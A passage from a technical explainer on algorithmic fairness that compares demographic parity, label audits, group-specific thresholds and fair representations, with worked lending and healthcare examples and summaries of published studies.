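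The cost records may have been accurate. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group 0 and $750 on patients in group 1, and offers extra care to everyone whose predicted costs are at least $3,000. Patients in group 0 qualify with three conditions, while those in group 1 need four. If the predictions are perfect, the system is calibrated and satisfies equalised odds with respect to cost. Akpinar and colleagues similarly warn that when a hospital enforces equalised odds on such a label, the minority patients it selects may still be sicker than the other patients it selects.

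Parity repairs this if the groups are equally ill. Within each group, costs rise with the number of conditions, so equal acceptance rates mean both groups qualify at the same level of illness. But suppose 10 per cent of group 0 and 20 per cent of group 1 have at least three conditions. If the hospital accepts 10 per cent of each group, half the patients in group 1 who need the care go without it. In this case parity reduces the harm from a bad label but also prevents the hospital from removing that harm completely.

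Ranking patients by cost can also put them in the wrong order within a group, for example if people who live far from a clinic use it less. Parity can't correct that, because it gives the extra places in group 1 to the next most expensive patients, who may not be the next most ill. The better remedy is to predict the number of conditions or some other direct measure of health.

Missing data and misleading labels can be hard to tell apart. Favier and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud and its system rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risks. The register behind the system relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens for the same conduct, the register contained too many fraudulent foreigners and too few fraudulent Dutch people.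 The excess of foreigners labeled as fraudulent distorts the proportions in much the same way as missing records of non-fraudulent foreigners would.

### When one group's data are noisier

Parity can hold exactly while one group gets much worse decisions. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 300 applicants are qualified, and the lender accepts the 300 with the highest scores. The lender's data are less informative about group 1, perhaps because more people in that group have short credit histories.

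| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted | 300 | 300 |
| Qualified people among them | 270 | 180 |
| Unqualified people among them | 30 | 120 |
| Qualified people refused | 30 | 120 |
| Total errors | 60 | 240 |

The parity gap is zero and the base rates are equal, so the lower limit on errors under parity is also zero. But errors are still four times as common in group 1 as in group 0. A qualified applicant has a 90 per cent chance of getting a loan in group 0 and a 60 per cent chance in group 1.

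Parity can cost the lender money too, even when base rates are equal. Suppose a default again costs four times the profit on a repaid loan, so the break-even repayment rate is 80 per cent. Without parity, the lender would accept the 300 people from group 0, of whom 90 per cent repay, and nobody from group 1. In units of the profit on one repaid loan, lending to group 0 earns 270 − 4 × 30 = 150, while lending to group 1 loses 4 × 120 − 180 = 300. Lending to everyone would therefore lose 150, so a lender that has to satisfy parity would do best to lend to nobody.

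Adding noise to group 0's data would equalise the error rates only by raising group 0's. The useful remedy is better information about group 1, such as rent payment records if they predict repayment. An encoder can't add this information, because it only recodes data the producer already has.

Noisy labels cause a different problem. If a random tenth of the labels in group 1 are wrong, a true base rate of 30 per cent appears as 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34 per cent. If group 0 has the same true base rate and accurate labels, the groups seem to differ when they don't, and parity seems to require errors. A perfect classifier would also seem to be wrong about 10 per cent of group 1. An auditor therefore has to check whether the mistakes are in the predictions or in the test labels before concluding that a classifier works badly for one group.

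### How to check the labels

The simplest check is to re-examine a random sample of records from each group. In the lending example, an auditor could draw 200 of group 1's 800 recorded defaulters and compare the officers' entries with the payment logs. If the officers mislabelled repayers, about 50 of the 200 entries will be wrong, and the estimated true base rate will be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, with a margin of error of about 0.05. If the recorded difference between the groups is real, none will be wrong. The auditor should also sample the recorded repayers, since some of them may have defaulted, and should not know which group a file comes from. The audit will not work if the auditor relies on the officers' own notes.

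If the record is accurate but may measure the wrong thing, the auditor needs a second measure of the outcome, such as diagnoses instead of costs, or surveys of offending instead of arrests. The auditor should then compare people from different groups who have the same score. If those in one group are consistently sicker, the label understates that group's needs. The second measure can also be flawed, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses too.

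A third difficulty is that a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that this makes mistakes about qualified people especially hard to correct. The remedy is to accept a few applicants at random. If a bank lends to 200 randomly chosen applicants from each group, it can estimate the difference in base rates to within about 0.10, enough to distinguish a difference of 0.20 from none. But in the lending example, at least 240 of those 400 loans would probably default.

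The bank could run a cheaper, targeted trial by lending to 50 randomly chosen people in group 1 with good histories and tracking their payments automatically. All 50 would repay if the officers had been mislabelling repayers, but only about 25 would if the difference is real. Random acceptance provides no information about people who never apply, and it is much harder to justify where a wrong acceptance could injure someone.

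Under the roles described at the start, these checks are mainly the job of the data consumer and the regulator, because the producer may never see the consumer's labels. The producer can compare its data with a complete list of applicants to check whether some kinds of people are missing.

Once someone has estimated how often the labels are wrong, they can correct for it directly. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2020) models the recorded labels as true labels that a biased agent has overwritten, and corrects the bias by reweighting the data. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets the user describe the suspected bias as a probability model, then trains a classifier to predict the unbiased labels. Both approaches depend on describing the bias correctly.

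Correcting the labels directly has an advantage over parity because it doesn't assume the groups are equal. If an audit of the lending records found that officers had mislabelled half of group 1's repayers, the corrected base rate would be 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, and parity would require no errors. If it found that they had mislabelled only a tenth, the corrected rate would be 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22. Most of the recorded difference would then be real, and so would most of the errors parity requires.

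## Enforcing parity on the decision instead of the representation

A bank that makes only one kind of decision, and may use A when making it, can satisfy demographic parity without an encoder. It trains an ordinary model to estimate each applicant's chance of repayment, then sets a separate threshold for each group so that the acceptance rates match. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this kind of adjustment, called postprocessing, in 2016 to equalise error rates, which is more complicated than equalising acceptance rates.

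### Setting a threshold for each group

The bank proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate every applicant's chance of repayment as accurately as possible, using A if it helps.
2. Rank the applicants within each group by this estimate.
3. For a given acceptance rate r, accept the top share r of each group. If the cut falls among people with the same estimate, choose between them at random.
4. Calculate the expected errors for different values of r and pick the rate with the fewest.

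Take the earlier bank that knew only each applicant's chance of repayment: 0.85, 0.55 or 0.10 for 200 people each in group 0, and 0.70, 0.40 or 0.05 for 100, 100 and 200 people in group 1. Agarwal and Deshpande prove in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* that the bank needs to check only the rates at which the estimate changes in one of the groups (plus zero and 100 per cent, which are much worse here):

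| Acceptance rate | Expected errors, group 0 | Expected errors, group 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 195 | 80 | 275 |
| 33% | 160 | 87 | 247 |
| 50% | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 67% | 140 | 160 | 300 |

Under parity, a rate of one-third gives the fewest errors, 247 compared with 220 without parity. A rate of one-half adds only about three errors and means 500 loans instead of 333, as many as the bank would make without parity. A regulator worried about levelling down could therefore insist on the higher rate with little loss of accuracy. If defaults cost more than refusals, the bank can weight the two kinds of error before adding them up, which may favour a lower rate.

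No rule that satisfies parity has fewer expected errors than group thresholds. Suppose a bank accepts someone in group 0 whose chance of repaying is 0.55 and refuses someone in the same group whose chance is 0.85. Swapping the two decisions leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and removes 0.60 expected errors. When no such swap can reduce errors further, the bank is accepting the people in each group who are most likely to repay. The argument also covers every classifier trained on a representation that is independent of A, so for a single known task an encoder can at best equal group thresholds. It assumes, however, that the estimated chances of repaying are accurate for both groups.

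### Comparisons on real data

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether more elaborate methods do better in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, mostly from recent US census surveys with race as A. For each task, they compared 20 combinations of method and model, including LFR, and tried 50 random settings of each.

Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes made thresholds look worse in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while allowing rival methods a small gap, and the rivals often started from a better underlying model. To correct for the second mistake, they took each model trained for fairness and reset its group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone, a step they call unprocessing. This shows how good the model's scores are before any fairness requirement is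 applied. They then chose the model with the highest accuracy after this step and set its thresholds for each permitted gap in error rates.

That model matched or beat all the others at every gap, on every dataset. On three of the five census tasks, it had originally been trained with a fairness method, but unprocessing showed that its advantage came from more accurate scores. LFR achieved small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy.

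The study is limited here because its criterion was equalised odds and it included no images or text. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested parity on photographs, trying to cut the parity gap by 80 per cent on eight tasks, such as recognising a smile. Group thresholds succeeded on all eight, relabelling the training data on four, and adding a parity penalty to the training loss on one. When the target was only a 50 per cent cut, the methods that reached it had similar accuracy. More recently, Parikh and colleagues found similar evidence on the Dutch census, where aligning only the final score preserved more accuracy than aligning the whole representation.

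None of these comparisons tests a representation on tasks its producer didn't know about. Whoever sets the thresholds has to know A and repeat the procedure for every new task.

### Matching distributions of numerical predictions

Some decisions depend on a number, such as the size of a loan. Parity then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in each group. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, show that for many measures of error, the best such predictions depend only on a person's rank within their group. Their procedure has four steps:

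1. Fit an ordinary predictor for each group on one part of the data.
2. Apply the predictors to the rest of the data and replace each prediction with its rank, meaning the share of the person's group with the same or a lower prediction.
3. Find the increasing function of rank that best predicts everyone's actual outcomes, with the groups pooled.
4. For a new person, make the ordinary prediction, look up its rank and apply the function.

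Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, apart from ties, so applying one function to them gives every group the same distribution. If the measure is squared error, the function is a weighted average:

Q(u) = p₀Q₀(u) + p₁Q₁(u)

where Q₀(u) and Q₁(u) are the ordinary predictions at rank u in each group, and p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. Suppose the ordinary prediction for the median applicant is a loan of $50,000 in group 0 and $40,000 in group 1. With 600 and 400 applicants, both median applicants get 0.6 × 50,000 + 0.4 × 40,000 = $46,000. The squared error at that rank rises on average by 0.6 × 0.4 × 10,000², so matching costs little where the groups' predictions are already close. The same average applies to estimated probabilities trained with cross-entropy, and produces scores that satisfy parity at every threshold.

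On data about 1,994 American communities, the method predicted violent crime with less error than an earlier method while keeping the groups' distributions close. The earlier method searched for the fair prediction nearest to an ordinary prediction, which is not generally the fair one with the smallest error.

Ranking within groups doesn't work if A is continuous, such as exact age, because few people share a value. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) uses a weaker criterion, which requires only that the average prediction be the same for every value of A. During training, a second model estimates the main model's average prediction for each value of A, and the main model is penalised for the variance of those estimates. This worked well even when A consisted of ten percentages describing a community's population. But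 the spread of predictions can still differ between values of A, so applying a threshold can produce a large parity gap, as it can with LFR.

### The charge of unequal treatment

Group thresholds treat people differently because of their group. At an acceptance rate of one-third, the bank in the example lends to some people in group 1 with a 40 per cent chance of repayment but refuses everyone in group 0 with a 55 per cent chance. In US hiring, Title VII has banned different cut-off scores for different groups on employment tests since 1991. Lohaus and colleagues note that European law allows more latitude in correcting indirect discrimination.

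If the scores understate group 1's chances, a common threshold would itself treat equally creditworthy people differently. If the scores are accurate, any defence of separate thresholds has to rely on one of the moral reasons for parity discussed earlier.

A bank could try to avoid the charge by using A in training but not in individual decisions. According to *The cost of fairness in classification*, the best rule then adjusts each person's threshold by the probability that they belong to a group. In the running example, the bank accepts an applicant with data x if

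P(Y = 1 | x) > ½ + μ · (g(x) − 0.6)

where g(x) is the probability that the applicant belongs to group 0, 0.6 is that group's share of applicants, and the bank raises μ until the parity gap is small enough. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) also finds that the best rule relies on these probabilities.

This can be harder to defend than open group thresholds. In the neighbourhood lending example, 86 per cent of applicants in the north belonged to group 0, compared with 27 per cent in the south. If μ is 0.2 and the bank can guess group membership only from location, the threshold is 0.55 in the north and 0.43 in the south. A member of group 1 with a 45 per cent chance of repayment is then refused in the north but approved in the south, because most applicants in the north belong to group 0.

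Neural networks trained for parity can learn to do something similar to shifting the decision threshold by group, even if nobody intends it. Lohaus and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities with a penalty on the parity gap, for 72 pairs of task and sensitive attribute. In 71 of them, a linear probe tended to recover the group more accurately from the network's last layer as the penalty increased. They then built a network with one output for the task and one for the group, and used a weighted sum of the two to make decisions, which in effect shifts the threshold according to the inferred group. Its decisions matched those of a parity-trained network about as closely as did those of the same parity-trained network retrained from a different random start.

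To see how much the inferred group mattered, Lohaus and colleagues replaced each person's group output with a typical value for the other group. In the fairest networks for predicting whether a face was labelled attractive, up to 30 per cent of decisions changed, compared with about 7 per cent when they only retrained a network. Few decisions changed when the penalty had reduced the parity gap only slightly. The test uses an approximation of the network, so it can show a pattern but can't prove that a particular person lost out because of their sex. They argue that such networks are probably unlawful in many US settings, and call for the law to change.

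They did not test fair representations and don't expect the finding to apply there, since the final layer should contain no information about A. This is reassuring only for encoders that take X alone. An encoder that also takes A, as LFR does, can give different codes to people with identical X, so the data producer makes the adjustment instead of the bank.

### The cost of mistrust

The main reason to use a representation despite its lower accuracy is that the regulator doesn't trust the data consumer. McNamara and colleagues call the price of this protection the cost of mistrust. They score a decision rule by

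R = R_Y − λ · R_A

where R_Y is the cost of the rule's errors as a prediction of Y, R_A is the cost of its errors as a prediction of A, and λ is the weight on fairness. A low score is good, because it means that the decisions predict the label well and reveal little about the group. The cost of mistrust is the lowest score achievable with Z minus the lowest achievable with X. It therefore measures what a well-meaning bank loses because the regulator treats it as untrustworthy.

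Using Z causes no performance loss if the best rule on the original data makes the same decision about everyone who shares a value of Z. An encoder that gives every distinct record its own value meets this condition but provides no protection. Zero performance loss is therefore no reason to approve an encoder without a separate limit on the parity gap.

If Z is a cleaned copy of the original record, McNamara and colleagues prove that the cost is at most

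(l_Y + λ · l_A) × (average distance between X and Z)

where l_Y and l_A are the most that the probabilities of Y = 1 and A = 1 can change when a record moves by one unit of distance. If these are 0.1 and 0.2, λ is 0.5 and the average distance is 0.3, the cost is at most 0.06. In their experiments on Adult and on criminal-justice records from Florida, the cost rose as the encoder hid A more thoroughly, but errors in predicting the label rose only slightly.

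The regulator has to weigh this drawback against the harm a hostile bank could do. A bank with the original data could lend by neighbourhood and have a parity gap of 0.60, while a certificate might limit the gap to 0.05. A representation also makes it harder to comply in bad faith. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who satisfies a rule about acceptance rates by deliberately picking unqualified people from one group, which the employer can't do if the representation prevents it from identifying that group.

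Group-specific thresholds are likely the better choice if the regulator can audit a few banks that each make one kind of decision. A fair representation is more useful when it has many users or when nobody knows what they will predict from it.

### When a representation costs no extra accuracy

To match the accuracy of the best group thresholds, Agarwal and Deshpande build a fair representation from ranks. The producer ranks each group by its chance of repayment, cuts both rankings wherever the chance changes in either group, and gives each slice a code. In the lending example, this produces five codes:

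| Code | Share of each group | People in group 0 | People in group 1 | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 150 at 0.85 | 100 at 0.70 | 79% |
| 2 | 8% | 50 at 0.85 | 33 at 0.40 | 67% |
| 3 | 17% | 100 at 0.55 | 67 at 0.40 | 49% |
| 4 | 17% | 100 at 0.55 | 67 at 0.05 | 35% |
| 5 | 33% | 200 at 0.10 | 133 at 0.05 | 8% |

Every code is equally common in both groups, so any classifier that uses only the codes satisfies parity. A bank that wants to minimise its errors accepts codes 1 and 2, where most people repay. It therefore accepts one-third of each group, the same share as under the best thresholds. Releasing five codes is more useful than releasing a single yes-or-no decision, because banks with different costs for defaults and refusals can choose their own cut-offs.

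The producer assigns codes at random among people with the same chance, such as the 200 people in group 0 whose chance is 0.85. This randomness can reduce errors. In one of Agarwal and Deshpande's examples, the only non-random rules that satisfy parity accept everyone or nobody and are wrong half the time, while a rule that accepts a random half of one group is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. But randomness can also give two identical applicants different decisions.

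The construction needs every applicant's A and assumes that the producer knows each applicant's true chance of repayment. Like a single released decision, the codes may also be useless for other tasks.

### Encoders for equalised odds

A decision-maker who wants equalised odds and can use A for each applicant can set thresholds for that criterion too, though this may require some random decisions. If A is available only during training, a class-conditional encoder is an alternative. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train one with two adversaries, which try to recover A among people with Y = 0 and among people with Y = 1. The encoder and the classifier minimise

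BER(Y) − λ · [BER(A among Y = 0) + BER(A among Y = 1)]

while the adversaries try to reduce their own errors. BER, the balanced error rate, is here the share of true 1s that a network predicts as 0 plus the share of true 0s that it predicts as 1. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace it with cross-entropy and give the rarer class more weight.

Using the balanced error for the label as well helps to equalise the groups' overall error rates. Under equalised odds, these differ by

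|π₀ − π₁| · |FPR − FNR|

where π₀ and π₁ are the base rates, and FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30, the difference is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Reducing the sum of the two rates limits how far apart they can be.

On Adult, the difference in error rates was about 0.12 for the other methods. This method reduced it almost to zero at the strongest setting but made more errors in total. On COMPAS, where the two labels are about equally common, it lost less accuracy than the other fair encoders.

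Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfect class-conditional alignment keeps the parity gap at or below the difference in base rates. This is a weak promise on Adult, where an ordinary network's gap was already slightly smaller than that difference. ("What parity costs when base rates differ" gives measured gaps.)

### Matching the method to the situation

The table assumes that the decision-maker has already chosen a fairness criterion and checked the labels.

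| Situation | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Parity on one known task, and the law allows use of A for each decision | Group thresholds on the most accurate score available | People with the same score can get different decisions |
| Parity on one known task, with A available only in training | Thresholds adjusted by the probability of group membership, or a parity penalty | The model may infer A and affect the wrong people |
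| Parity of numerical predictions, with A available | Ranks within each group and one common function | Everyone's prediction depends on their group |
| Equal average predictions, with A continuous or made up of many numbers | A penalty on differences in average predictions | Spread and extremes can still differ |
| Parity on one known label, with a consumer who must not see A | Random codes built from ranks within each group | Some decisions are arbitrary, and the producer needs labels |
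| Parity on several or unknown tasks, with consumers the regulator does not trust | An encoder with marginal alignment, preferably with a certificate | Usually the largest loss of accuracy |
| Equalised odds on one known task, with A available for each decision | Group thresholds chosen to equalise error rates | May require random decisions |
| Equalised odds on one known task, with A available only in training | A class-conditional encoder | Depends on accurate labels and leaves a parity gap |
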